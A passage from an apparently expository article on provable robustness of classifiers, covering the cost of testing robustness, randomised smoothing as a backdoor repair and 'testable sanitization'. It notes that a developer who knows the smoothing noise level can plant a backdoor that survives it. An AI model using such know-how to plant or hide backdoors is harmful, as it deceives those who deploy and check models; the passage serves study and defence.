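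When r is small enough, the running time is about d to the power of K²/η², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the known lower bound for learning the same classifiers without robustness, at least for algorithms that learn from averages. The running time is still far from practical. For d = 3,072, K = 1 and η = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, so the algorithm would take around 10³⁴⁹ steps. The Gaussian assumption excludes the hard task that Bubeck and colleagues constructed, but it also excludes photographs.

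Other recent work repairs classifiers instead of testing them, which could help even when backdoors are undetectable. The simplest repair is randomised smoothing, which averages the classifier's answers over random noise. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise, but a developer who knows the noise level can plant one that needs larger changes. Lange and colleagues also describe "testable sanitization", which other researchers announced in 2026. It takes a supposedly robust classifier and some data, and either rejects the classifier or returns a similar one that is robust. This works for any data distribution, but the guaranteed radius shrinks by a factor of about √d. For CIFAR-10, if the original classifier was supposed to withstand ℓ2 changes of size 1, the returned one would be guaranteed to withstand changes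 of only about 0.018, which is less than 5/255 for the whole image.
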